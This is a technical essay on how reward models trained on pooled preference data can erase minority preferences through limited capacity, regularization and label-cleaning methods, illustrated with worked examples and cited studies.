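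They also find that features can share dimensions with less error when they are rarely active. A cue to a small group is rare almost by definition, so a network may represent it partially. Their network learned sums of squares, so applying this result to preferences is an extrapolation. Partial representation may not improve accuracy on the group. In the length example with $w$ at 1.39, the minority's accuracy stays at 20% as $v$ falls from 0 towards −1.39, and then jumps to 80%, whereas log loss would improve much earlier.

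### One direction for a hundred users

A reward model can fail to capture a small group's preferences even when every judge is identified. Suppose 90 users care only about feature $A$ of a response, such as its detail, and 10 care only about feature $B$, such as its humor. Each user gives their feature a weight of 1. In a low-rank reward model, such as the one in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, each user has personal coefficients on a few shared directions.

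With only one shared direction, at an angle $\theta$ from $A$ towards $B$, the total squared error in the users' weights is

$$E(\theta) = 90\sin^2\theta + 10\cos^2\theta$$

This is smallest at $\theta = 0$. The model keeps $A$, describes the 90 users perfectly and gives the other ten a weight of zero on everything. It then predicts 50/50 for those ten on every pair, so it represents them as having no preference, whereas the small model in the length example reversed the minority's preference.

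If the ten users weighted $B$ by $s$ instead of 1, the second term would become $10s^2\cos^2\theta$. The model would keep $B$ only if $10s^2 > 90$, so their preference would have to be more than three times as strong. For a minority of share $\alpha$, the threshold is $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, which is almost ten for a 1% minority. In training on comparisons, strength would matter less than this calculation suggests, because a stronger preference only makes a person's choices more consistent. When two responses differ by one unit of $B$, a person with a weight of 1 picks the one with more $B$ in 73% of cases, and a person with a weight of 3 does so in 95%.

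In this kind of model, a minority that wants the opposite of what the majority wants needs less capacity than one that cares about something else. If the ten users weighted $A$ by −1, the same single direction would describe everyone, with a coefficient of 1 for the 90 and −1 for the ten.

Sharing some preferences with the other 90 users does not fully protect the ten either. Suppose all 100 also weight a third feature, $C$, by 1. The best single direction then weights $C$, $A$ and $B$ in the proportions 1, 0.94 and 0.06. The model correctly represents the ten users as liking $C$, though at about half the true strength. It also wrongly represents them as liking $A$ and nearly ignores their preference for $B$.

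These calculations are a version of principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes data with a few directions. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, write the matrix whose leading directions ordinary PCA keeps as

$$\bar\Sigma = \sum_a q_a \Sigma_a$$

where $\Sigma_a$ describes the variation within group $a$ and $q_a$ is the group's weight, often its share. They also study a penalty on the worst-off group's loss, and show that under certain conditions it amounts to ordinary PCA with different group weights. In the 90/10 example with two features, this penalty has no effect until its strength reaches 0.8. The best direction then jumps to halfway between $A$ and $B$, and the model represents every user as liking both features equally. On a pair that trades $A$ against $B$, it predicts no preference for anyone.

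Adding a second direction solves the problem without this sacrifice. In *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues prove more generally that one extra dimension is enough to give two groups equal losses while matching the lowest worst-group loss possible without it. They also found that PCA on photographs of faces had a higher error for women than for men even when they sampled the two equally often. A group's loss therefore depends on how many directions the group needs as well as on its share of the data.

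In data on musical taste, some preferences lie far down the list of directions. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, ran PCA on the listening habits of 1,867 users of LastFM, a music platform, across 1,529 artists. Halving the initial error took 78 components on average for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. A model with 100 components would thus capture much of the listening to popular artists and little of the listening to obscure ones. The study groups artists instead of people, so it shows the loss of rare tastes but does not measure accuracy for the users who hold them.

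Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, found that low-dimensional models widen the gap in rank between popular and obscure items. They also proved that the number of dimensions limits how many different rankings such a model can produce.

### What the No-Free-Fairness theorems cover

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves three theorems about why a system may work worse for one group. The theorem most relevant to capacity concerns the class of models, and the other two concern the task and the sample size.

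A model $h$ has mean loss $a(h)$, which could be its error rate. Its mean loss is $a_b(h)$ on group $b$, which has share $p_b$, and $a_{\bar b}(h)$ on everyone else. The ratio $\varepsilon = a_{\bar b}(h)/a_b(h)$ equals 1 when the two losses are equal and is below 1 when the loss is higher on group $b$.

Theorem 3 assumes that no model in a class $\mathcal{H}$ serves group $b$ perfectly, even one chosen for that group alone. If the lowest possible cost for the group is $a_b^* > 0$, then every model $h$ in the class satisfies

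$$a(h) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\, a_b^*\,\big[1 - p_b\,\mathbf{1}\{\varepsilon > 1\}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 unless group $b$ does better than everyone else. The proof for $\varepsilon \le 1$ takes one line:

$$a(h) = p_b\,a_b(h) + (1-p_b)\,\varepsilon\,a_b(h) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,a_b(h) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,a_b^*$$

Suppose a minority always prefers medium-length answers to both short and long ones. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that if three responses lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear score can produce only two of their six possible rankings, neither of which puts the middle response first. If half of the minority's comparisons are between short and medium answers and half between medium and long ones, a linear score in length gets exactly half of them right, so $a_b^* = 0.5$. Equal treatment ($\varepsilon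 = 1$) then requires a linear score to predict both groups' preferences no better than a coin flip, giving an overall error of at least 50%. Adding a squared-length term to the score removes the problem.

Theorem 1 has the same inequality but replaces $a_b^*$ with the group's loss under the best rule of any kind. Hidden context or inconsistent choices can make this loss positive, and a larger model cannot lower it.

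Theorem 2 concerns classification tasks in which a perfect rule exists but the learner has only $n$ examples. The proof divides the people outside group $b$ into at least $2n$ types, so any learner has to guess the labels of at least half of those types. This shows that for every learning algorithm there is some task on which the expected ratio $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/4 (with a lower limit on the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Finite data can therefore lead to large errors, but the theorem doesn't establish that a disparity between groups is unavoidable, because the bound allows a ratio of 1, which corresponds to equality.

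Theorem 3 also doesn't account for the groups competing for capacity, which is the main mechanism in the length example. The small model would set $w = -1.39$ and have a 20% error rate if it were trained on the minority alone, so $a_b^* = 0.2$, the same as for the larger model. When it is trained on everyone, its error rates are 20% for the majority and 80% for the minority, which makes $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The theorem then guarantees an overall error of at least 5%, far below the actual 26%.

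Research on multi-group learning, which looks for one predictor that does well on every group, describes this competition better. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) considers cases in which no single model in a class is best for all groups. According to *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026), a predictor that does well on every group will generally lie outside the class. In the length example, the class contains models with positive $w$ and models with negative $w$, but serving both groups requires $w$ to be positive for some prompts and negative for others.

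To find out why a small model fails to predict the minority's preferences, developers can train a model of the same size on the minority's data alone. If it performs badly but a larger model trained on the same data does well, the small model cannot represent those preferences. If it performs well but the small model trained on both groups does not, the groups may be competing for capacity. Hidden context would produce the same result, so the next step is to test whether a larger joint model does better.

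### Preferences that everyone shares

Limited capacity can also erase a preference that nobody disputes. Under Pareto optimality, a basic requirement from voting theory, $a$ should rank above $b$ if everyone prefers $a$ to $b$. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that training a linear reward model on average loss can violate this requirement. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure can persist for polynomial scores of any fixed degree. They prove the same for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given suitable limits on the networks' parameters.

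The proof for polynomials uses two blocs of voters, for instance two thirds and one third of the total, who disagree about every pair of responses except one. The two responses in the undisputed pair have almost identical features, so misordering them adds very little to the loss. Disputed pairs with larger feature differences determine the shape of the polynomial, which then misorders the undisputed pair.

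Hollender and Kraiczy compare the model's limited capacity to a finite budget, where common and large differences have the most influence on how it is allocated. A minority preference about a subtle difference between responses is therefore vulnerable even if the group is fairly large.

The construction needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of high enough degree could give each of the 8 responses its own score, and the Borda result would then guarantee the right order for the undisputed pair. But that polynomial can also fail on a larger set of responses, so whether a model has enough capacity depends on how varied its data are.

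### An early experiment with decision trees

Cunningham and Delany (2020), *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, used records of whether 7,214 criminal defendants reoffended to test the effect of model size. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves through yes-or-no questions and makes one prediction per leaf. They trained one tree with 30 leaves and another with 1,349. A tree with few leaves has few questions, and a question that separates out a small group improves the total fit only a little.

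In the data, 46% of all defendants reoffended, compared with 38% of white defendants, who made up about a third of the total. Both trees predicted reoffending less often than it occurred. The smaller tree, with 30 leaves, underpredicted it more, especially for white defendants. Yet that tree was more accurate on new cases, so a developer choosing by overall accuracy would have picked it.

The larger tree's better score doesn't show that it learned the group's pattern, because the score was the number of predicted reoffenders divided by the actual number. A tree that memorizes its training data can get a group's proportion right while picking the wrong people, and the 1,349-leaf tree generalized worse than the smaller one. The comparison does show that a small model can exaggerate the most common outcome.

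Their other comparison is more convincing. On census data in which 11% of women earned more than $50,000, a model built from 5 small trees predicted this for only 6% of women. A model with 50 trees came closer to the true figure and was slightly more accurate overall, at 86% against 85%. Neither experiment used preference data, and neither set of results includes accuracy for the smaller group.

### When the smaller group keeps its preference

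Several conditions can prevent this mechanism or make it harmless, including broad agreement between the groups. If the two groups in the length example disagreed on only a tenth of their comparisons, the minority would lose six points of accuracy overall under the small model, though still sixty on the disputed pairs. The model would use most of its capacity for patterns that help both groups. The filtering in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* relies on this overlap between groups.

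The cue may also be easy to use, as in the length example, where a fixed phrase takes one extra parameter, but real cues can be much harder to interpret. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and general language models a description of a user and asked which of two responses the user would prefer. The best models were right more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant facts, but less than 75% of the time when given the user's full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style. The full profile included the relevant facts, so the lower figure reflects difficulty in finding or using them. The 99% figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given just the relevant facts.

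A model can also use a cue in the wrong way. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a user's past comparisons into the input of a reward model, then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected". The new labels described someone with the opposite tastes, but about 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did make some use of the comparisons, since including them in one test raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. The researchers suspect the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics of a user's earlier questions. More capacity would not necessarily fix this, because once a shortcut works on the training data, further training does little to push the model toward the harder pattern.

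Finally, if the model has enough capacity for both groups, their shares no longer matter. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) states the general principle that if a regression model can represent the true relationship, changing how often each kind of input occurs does not change the fitted relationship. In the length example, when the share of "Quick question" prompts falls from 10% of the data to 1%, the larger model keeps the same $w$ and $v$, but the small model's prediction moves from 0.74 to 0.79, further from what the minority wants.

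Developers can test for a lack of capacity without training a larger model. They can give more weight to prompts that contain a suspected cue and check whether the predictions on those prompts change. With plenty of data, a change means the model is not treating those prompts separately, as happens when it lacks capacity. If hidden context is the only problem, the predictions should stay the same, because the added weight does not change the mix of people behind each prompt.

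The test is less reliable for networks that can fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights affect such networks early in training but have less effect after repeated passes through the data. Reward models are usually trained for only one pass, so weighting should still affect them. Even then, a change in the predictions does not prove that the model is too small, since a penalty on $v$ can produce the same change in a model that is large enough.

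## How regularization removes rare preferences first

A model with enough parameters for both groups can still predict the majority's choice for everyone if training penalizes the weights that represent the difference between them. In the length example, the larger model has a shared weight $w$ and a correction $v$ that applies only to prompts beginning with "Quick question". Weight decay penalizes a large correction, while the correction reduces the loss only on the tenth of comparisons that come from the minority.

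### The penalty that flips the ranking

Let $\alpha$ be the minority's share of the comparisons, and put a penalty on the correction only. Training then minimizes

$$L(w,v) = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{maj}}(w) + \alpha\,L_{\text{min}}(w+v) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^2$$

Here $L_{\text{maj}}$ and $L_{\text{min}}$ are the expected log losses for people who choose the longer answer 80% and 20% of the time. Expected losses correspond to unlimited data, so scarcity plays no part in the result. Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $v$ to zero gives

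$$(1-\alpha)\big(\sigma(w)-0.8\big) + \alpha\big(\sigma(w+v)-0.2\big) = 0$$

$$\alpha\big(\sigma(w+v)-0.2\big) + \lambda v = 0$$

The model ranks the minority's answers wrongly when $w+v$ is positive. At the tipping point $w+v=0$, so $\sigma(w+v)=0.5$ and $v=-w$. The second equation then becomes $0.3\alpha = \lambda w$, and the first becomes

$$\sigma(w) = 0.8 - \frac{0.3\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This fixes $w$, and the critical penalty is $\lambda^* = 0.3\alpha/w$.

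For a 10% minority, $\sigma(w) = 0.8 - 0.033 = 0.767$, so $w = \ln(0.767/0.233) = 1.19$ and $\lambda^* = 0.03/1.19 \approx 0.025$. For a 40% minority, $\sigma(w) = 0.6$, so $w = \ln 1.5 = 0.405$ and $\lambda^* = 0.12/0.405 \approx 0.30$. The ranking flips only once as the penalty grows, because the loss has a single minimum for each $\lambda$ and only one value of $\lambda$ puts that minimum at $w+v=0$.

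A group four times as large can thus withstand a penalty twelve times as strong. A 1% minority loses its ranking at about 0.002, and two groups of equal size never do. For the 10% minority, the predictions change as follows:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Probability of "longer", majority's prompts | Probability of "longer", minority's prompts | Minority log loss | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
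| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 80% |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 20% |

The penalty flattens the preference first and reverses it later, and accuracy changes only at the reversal.

These thresholds are specific to the example and don't translate into settings for a real network. They depend on how strongly the network encodes the cue. If the feature behind $v$ were ten times as large, a correction one tenth the size would have the same effect, and the threshold would rise a hundredfold to 2.5. The thresholds also depend on the penalty not applying to $w$. With ordinary weight decay, which penalizes both weights, the threshold for a 10% minority rises only slightly, to 0.030, but no penalty reverses the ranking for a 40% minority.

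### Rare tokens and unlucky classes

We can directly test what weight decay does to rare patterns in language models. These models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a few tokens are far more common than the rest. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, with different amounts of weight decay and five random seeds per setting. They compared the usual training loss, which common tokens dominate, with a balanced loss that counts every distinct token equally.

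As the decay coefficient went from 0 to 1, the usual loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while the balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Most of the damage was to rare tokens, which hardly affect the loss developers usually monitor. Accuracy per token barely moved, from 98.80% to 98.71%. The models became less confident about rare tokens but still ranked the right one first, much like the flattening in the upper rows of the table above. All these figures come from the training data, so they don't measure how well the models would have predicted rare tokens in new text.

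Pinto and colleagues also apply an existing theoretical result in which rare tokens disappear entirely. The theory treats the network's final features as free variables and puts one penalty, $\lambda_W$, on the last layer's weights and another, $\lambda_H$, on the features. With a large vocabulary and $N$ training examples, the best solution ignores any token that occurs at most about

$$n_k \le \lambda_W\,\lambda_H\,N^2$$

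times. Doubling both penalties quadruples the number of occurrences a token needs. As in the length example, the cutoff applies to the best possible solution, so longer training would not remove it.

A rare token differs somewhat from a minority preference, though. The token is one of a language model's possible outputs, whereas a reward model has a single output and must detect the minority's pattern in its inputs.

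Regularization can also harm patterns that aren't rare. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained image classifiers with different amounts of weight decay on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are close to equal in size. Averaged over 20 runs, some classes gained accuracy as the decay increased and others lost it. In a test at 95% confidence, weight decay failed to improve 30% of the classes for ResNet-50 and 79% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. A class that fails to improve isn't necessarily harmed, but the result means that a setting chosen for its average accuracy can be wrong for many classes.

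The largest drops they report came from another regularizer, random cropping, which trains the network on parts of each picture. It cut accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% while raising average accuracy. If preferences behave like these classes, a reward model could lose more accuracy on one of two equally sized groups, because that group's preferences may require a more complex function.

### Minority collapse

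In a classifier with many classes, the last layer has one weight vector for each class, and the network picks the class whose vector best matches the input's features. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) found that when some classes are much rarer than others, the vectors of the rare classes can merge into one, which they call minority collapse. The network then gives all the rare classes the same probability on every input.

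Their analysis treats the features $h$ as free variables and limits the average squared length of both the weight vectors and the features:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\lVert w_k\rVert^2 \le E_W, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i}\lVert h_{k,i}\rVert^2 \le E_H$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $n_k$ the number of examples in class $k$. Without such limits, the network could keep lengthening its vectors until even the rarest classes were far apart. With them, it has to divide a fixed amount of length among all the distinctions it could draw. Separating two common classes improves the loss on many examples, while separating two rare ones improves it on a few.

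Fang and colleagues prove that the rare classes' vectors converge as the ratio of common to rare examples, $R$, goes to infinity. In their numerical solutions, the vectors merge completely at a finite $R$, which is lower when the limits are tighter. Weight decay acts as such a limit in real networks. When the researchers raised it tenfold in a network trained on small photographs, the collapse happened at a lower $R$. Lowering the decay raises the ratio at which collapse happens, but a large enough $R$ will still cause it.

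One of their experiments separates this effect from a shortage of examples. They kept five or six training images in each rare class and increased the number in each common class a thousandfold. Accuracy on the rare classes fell. In one case with ten types of clothing, it fell to 5.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network assigned most rare items to common classes.

Repeating the rare examples during training raised accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57% for one network, but only from 5.5% to 8.1% for another. The highest repetition rate, which balanced the classes completely, never gave the best test accuracy. Counting each minority comparison twice also helps in the length example, where it raises the critical penalty from 0.025 to 0.054.

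A reward model has no weight vector for each group, so minority collapse cannot happen to it in this exact form, but the cues that identify small groups could merge in a similar way. Suppose the 10% minority consists of two groups of 5%, one that writes "Quick question" and one that writes "Briefly". If each cue has its own penalized correction, the critical penalty halves from 0.025 to 0.013. A network that treated the two phrases as a single cue would need only one correction, and the critical penalty would stay at 0.025. That works well if both groups want short answers, but the network would lose any other difference between their preferences, such as in tone.

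### Early stopping, frozen layers, adapters and single passes

Developers restrict reward models in other ways that could have similar effects. For all four methods, the claims below about minority preferences are inferences from the length example and from experiments on other kinds of networks, not measurements on reward models.

Early stopping favors patterns that training learns quickly. If both weights in the length example start at zero, with no penalty, a 10% minority and gradient steps of size 0.1, the first step raises $w$ by 0.024 but lowers $v$ by only 0.003, because few comparisons affect $v$. The model ranks the minority's answers wrongly for about the first 300 steps. By then almost nine tenths of the total drop in mean loss has occurred, so a developer who stops when the loss curve looks flat might stop too soon. Optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each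 parameter, should narrow the difference in speed but may not eliminate it. Pinto and colleagues used a version of Adam and still found that their models learned rare tokens more slowly than common ones, and that weight decay widened the gap.

Reward models are usually trained for a single epoch, so the size of the dataset determines when training stops. With batches of 100 comparisons, 300 steps take 30,000 comparisons. In the example, a dataset of 10,000 would run out while the model still had the minority's preference reversed. The experiments on rare tokens are a poor guide to this case because they drew 640,000 sequences from only 25,000 reviews, so rare tokens were repeated many times during training.

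Short training also weakens weight decay. AdamW, the optimizer in those experiments, shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Over 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.1, the total shrinkage is 0.1%. The small number of steps probably restricts a reward model trained this briefly more than the decay does.

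Freezing layers prevents training from strengthening a cue that the pretrained network encodes weakly. The last layer then needs a large weight to use the cue, and weight penalties and early stopping both discourage large weights. Pretraining may also have discarded the cue. Balestriero and colleagues froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer to recognize 10,000 species. When they added random cropping to the pretraining, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%. A reward model with a frozen backbone could inherit such gaps from its language model.

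Low-rank adapters allow only a few directions of change, and weight decay can remove some of those. It penalizes the squared entries of both factors in the product $BA$, which amounts to penalizing the product's singular values, the strengths of those directions. In the low-rank example with 100 users, the direction for the 90 who care about detail has strength $\sqrt{90}\approx 9.5$, and the direction for the ten who care about humor has strength $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$. If the model minimizes half the squared error plus $\tau$ times the sum of the strengths, the penalty subtracts $\tau$ from each. At $\tau = 3.2$, the ten users' direction disappears, while the other keeps about two thirds of its strength.

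### Experiments where penalties did little harm or helped

A large benchmark found little sign that weight decay harms small groups, although the evidence so far suggests that it should. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, trained image classifiers with and without L2 weight decay, the ordinary kind, on seven datasets of faces, skin conditions and birds. For each dataset they calculated worst-group performance, the gap between groups and two measures of whether groups receive similar predictions.

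Of the 28 resulting differences, 21 were smaller than half a percentage point. Worst-group performance rose on four datasets and fell on three. The largest changes were on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset with land birds and water birds placed on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Weight decay raised worst-group accuracy there from 83.4% to 84.2%, well within the variation between runs, but worsened another fairness measure by 2.6 points. The choice of optimizer had a larger effect on worst-group accuracy on the same dataset, which ranged from 83.7% to 87.1%. L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, did more damage than weight decay. On one skin dataset, it cut worst-group performance by about 9 points compared with no penalty, though overall performance fell almost as much.

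This is good evidence that weight decay poses little risk when a developer tunes it and checks the results by group. It is weaker evidence about untuned settings, because Tan and colleagues chose their baseline models partly for how well they performed on each group. Their groups were also fairly large, with the smallest making up around a quarter of the data. In the length example, the preference of a group that size could survive a penalty of up to 0.089, more than three times the limit for a 10% minority. The groups also did not require opposite answers. Whether a skin lesion is malignant doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a model could use much the same function for both groups.

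Other researchers use penalties to help minorities. In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) penalize the features in a network's last layer instead of its weights. One part of the penalty acts on the features' singular values and removes weak directions, while the other shrinks all directions more evenly. They tested it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the data.

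| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 70.0% | 97.1% | 45.0% | 94.8% |
| Weight decay on the last layer | 78.9% | 89.7% | 44.8% | 95.8% |
| Elastic Representation | 79.8% | 89.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% |

The gain of nearly 8 points on CelebA did not reduce average accuracy. On Waterbirds, weight decay achieved almost the same improvement as the new method, and both lowered average accuracy by more than 7 points. The figures without a penalty come from earlier publications, so differences in experimental setup may explain part of the change.

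When Wen and colleagues strengthened the penalty on CelebA, accuracy rose for the smaller groups, people with blond hair, and fell for everyone else. When they then cut the other groups to about 1% of their original size, the trend reversed and the newly rare groups gained. This is the opposite of what the length example predicts. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report better worst-group performance on four datasets after regularizing the later layers of image networks by pruning, which removes some of their connections. But Balestriero and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning increased the bias against under-represented features.

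### Real preferences and misleading shortcuts

These results are compatible because a penalty acts on the patterns that increase it most, whether they help or hurt the minority. In the length example, the penalized term was the minority's real preference. In Waterbirds, the network does worse on the minority because it relies on the background, which usually matches the bird. A penalty that weakens this shortcut makes the network rely more on the bird.

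The same can happen with preferences. Suppose everyone wants the clearer answer and nobody cares about length. The model's measure of clarity favors the preferred answer 80% of the time in both groups. The clearer answer is also the longer one in 90% of the majority's comparisons, but in only 10% of the minority's. The minority supplies a tenth of the data, and nothing in the prompt identifies the minority's comparisons.

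Across the whole dataset, length predicts the preferred answer 82% of the time, slightly more often than measured clarity does. An unpenalized model therefore gives length the larger weight and ranks by length whenever the two conflict. It orders 90% of the majority's comparisons correctly and 10% of the minority's. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}u^2$ on the length weight $u$, clarity has the larger weight once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.015. Accuracy is then 80% for both groups, and overall accuracy falls from 82% to 80%.

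A penalty of 0.03 would preserve the minority's preference here but reverse it in the original length example. In both cases the penalty applies to one chosen weight, so its effect looks more selective than that of ordinary weight decay. If the penalty applied equally to clarity and length, length would keep the larger weight at every penalty strength, and the minority would gain nothing. This may partly explain why plain weight decay left worst-group accuracy on CelebA unchanged while a penalty on the features raised it. When a network encodes patterns unequally, weight decay suppresses the more weakly encoded one. Shortcuts tend to be simple features that networks learn easily, so ordinary decay may often leave them in place.

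A penalty can also suppress useful and misleading patterns at once. In a simulation, Wen and colleagues gave a model some features that predicted the outcome everywhere and others that reflected only the environment where the data came from. An L1 penalty set 68% of the misleading features to zero, but also 49% of the useful ones. Adding an L2 penalty lowered these figures to 56% and 35%. Both versions cut the error in a new environment to about a fifth of what it was without a penalty, so removing useful features did less harm than keeping the misleading ones. The opposite could be true for a preference that only a few people hold and that depends on a single feature.

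To find out which effect dominates in a particular reward model, developers can retrain it at several penalty strengths, with everything else fixed, and measure the minority's log loss on held-out comparisons where the groups disagree. If a weaker penalty lowers the minority's loss, the original penalty was suppressing a real preference. If it raises the loss, the original penalty was keeping the model from relying on a shortcut or memorizing chance patterns in the data.

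## When disagreement is treated as noise

Developers often clean preference data before training, or use training methods that are less sensitive to mistaken labels. But when each pair gets one anonymous vote, an 80/20 split can come from a consistent minority or from occasional mistakes by everyone, so a method that removes the mistakes can also remove a minority preference. If cleaning has removed that preference from the data, a larger reward model cannot learn it.

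### Voting and filtering

Suppose many pairs are like the earlier 80/20 case, with a consistent minority that always chooses $b$ over $a$. The usual treatments change the best prediction as follows:

| Treatment of the votes | Best prediction for $a$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Majority of three votes | 0.90 |
| Majority of five votes | 0.94 |
| Majority of five votes, without the 3–2 splits | 0.99 |
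| Label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Flipping every vote that a trained model rejects | 1.00 |

With majority voting, the minority's preference becomes the label for a pair only when its members happen to make up most of the voters. This happens 10% of the time with three votes and 6% with five, so collecting more votes removes more of the minority's preferences from the data. The merged label also isn't tied to any one judge, so it is no use for training a model that takes the judge's identity as an input.

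Dropping pairs with low agreement erases even more of the minority's preferences. With five votes per pair, discarding the 3–2 splits removes about a quarter of all pairs but 88% of those in which the minority's preferred response had won. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of rated responses, left out samples with high disagreement.

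More elaborate methods, such as the Dawid–Skene model from 1979 and its successor MACE, estimate how reliable each annotator is and give more weight to the reliable ones' votes. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested both in *NUTMEG*, using simulated votes from 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority, with five votes on each of 500 items. Like simple majority voting, both methods recovered the majority's true labels well but did worse on the minority's as the groups disagreed on more items. Both methods treat departures from the consensus as errors, so they cannot distinguish consistent dissent from carelessness.

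### Smoothing and flipping labels

Label smoothing keeps every vote but treats it as slightly uncertain. At strength $s$, the loss for one comparison becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -(1-s)\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected}) - s\log P(\text{rejected}\succ\text{chosen})$$

which moves the best prediction from $p$ to $(1-s)p + s(1-p)$. At $s=0.1$, a prediction of 0.80 becomes 0.74. If the prompt identifies the minority and the model can use that information, its prediction for them goes from 0.20 to 0.26. Uniform smoothing thus flattens preferences but does not reverse them.

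Random mistakes have the same effect, with the error rate in place of $s$, so they damage rankings less than one might expect. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reversing 30% of the labels at random had little effect on reward models' accuracy, though it made them less confident. On one dataset, their calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

Flipping labels is riskier. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on them. The researchers then reversed the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages and retrained. In the 80/20 example, the models would score $a$ above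 $b$, so every vote for $b$ would get a negative gap and flipping would turn it into a vote for $a$.

If the prompts reveal the group, the outcome depends on the capacity of the models that reject votes. In the length example with a 20% minority, everyone follows their own group's preference 80% of the time, and the minority's prompts begin with "Quick question". Models too small to use this phrase will favor the longer answer for everyone and reject every vote for the shorter one. Those votes are 32% of the total, and half are lapses by the majority while half reflect the minority's real preference. After flipping, both groups appear to choose the longer answer every time, and a larger model trained on these labels would learn that pattern. Models that can use the phrase reject only each group's lapses, so flipping makes the minority's preference clearer.

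The capacity test also fails on flipped labels, so developers need the original votes to run it. A model trained on the minority's flipped votes alone would favor the longer answer too, so it would match only 20% of the minority's original choices. The joint model would do the same, and the gap $G(c)$ would be zero.

Wang and colleagues compared held-out labels with GPT-4's choices as evidence that the rejected labels were wrong. The two agreed on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest score gaps, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. But a minority with tastes unlike GPT-4's would produce the same pattern. The models trained without flipping or smoothing also predicted the original held-out human labels better, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to noise. However, random mistakes on new pairs are unpredictable, so those models had probably learned something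 systematic, perhaps a minority preference or a bias that many annotators shared. Wang and colleagues recommend flipping and smoothing only if developers can accurately identify the noisy labels.

Developers have since applied similar ideas to far more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes automatically curating tens of millions of preference pairs, using a "gold" reward model trained on human-verified examples to approximate true human preferences. Its developers also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and reusing them. Whether minority preferences survive this curation depends on how well the gold model represents them.

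### Averaging the weights of several models

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) try to keep the reward model from memorizing bad labels, without changing the labels. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, with different settings and data orders, and average their weights into a single model. When they swapped 25% of the training labels at random, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble that averages predictions. It was also more accurate on summaries unlike those in training.

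Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Averaging predictions gives the feature a strength proportional to $p_j$, while averaging weights makes it proportional to $p_j^2$, because the feature has to be present in both layers. With weight averaging, a feature that every run learns keeps its full strength, but one that a fifth of the runs learn keeps only 4%.

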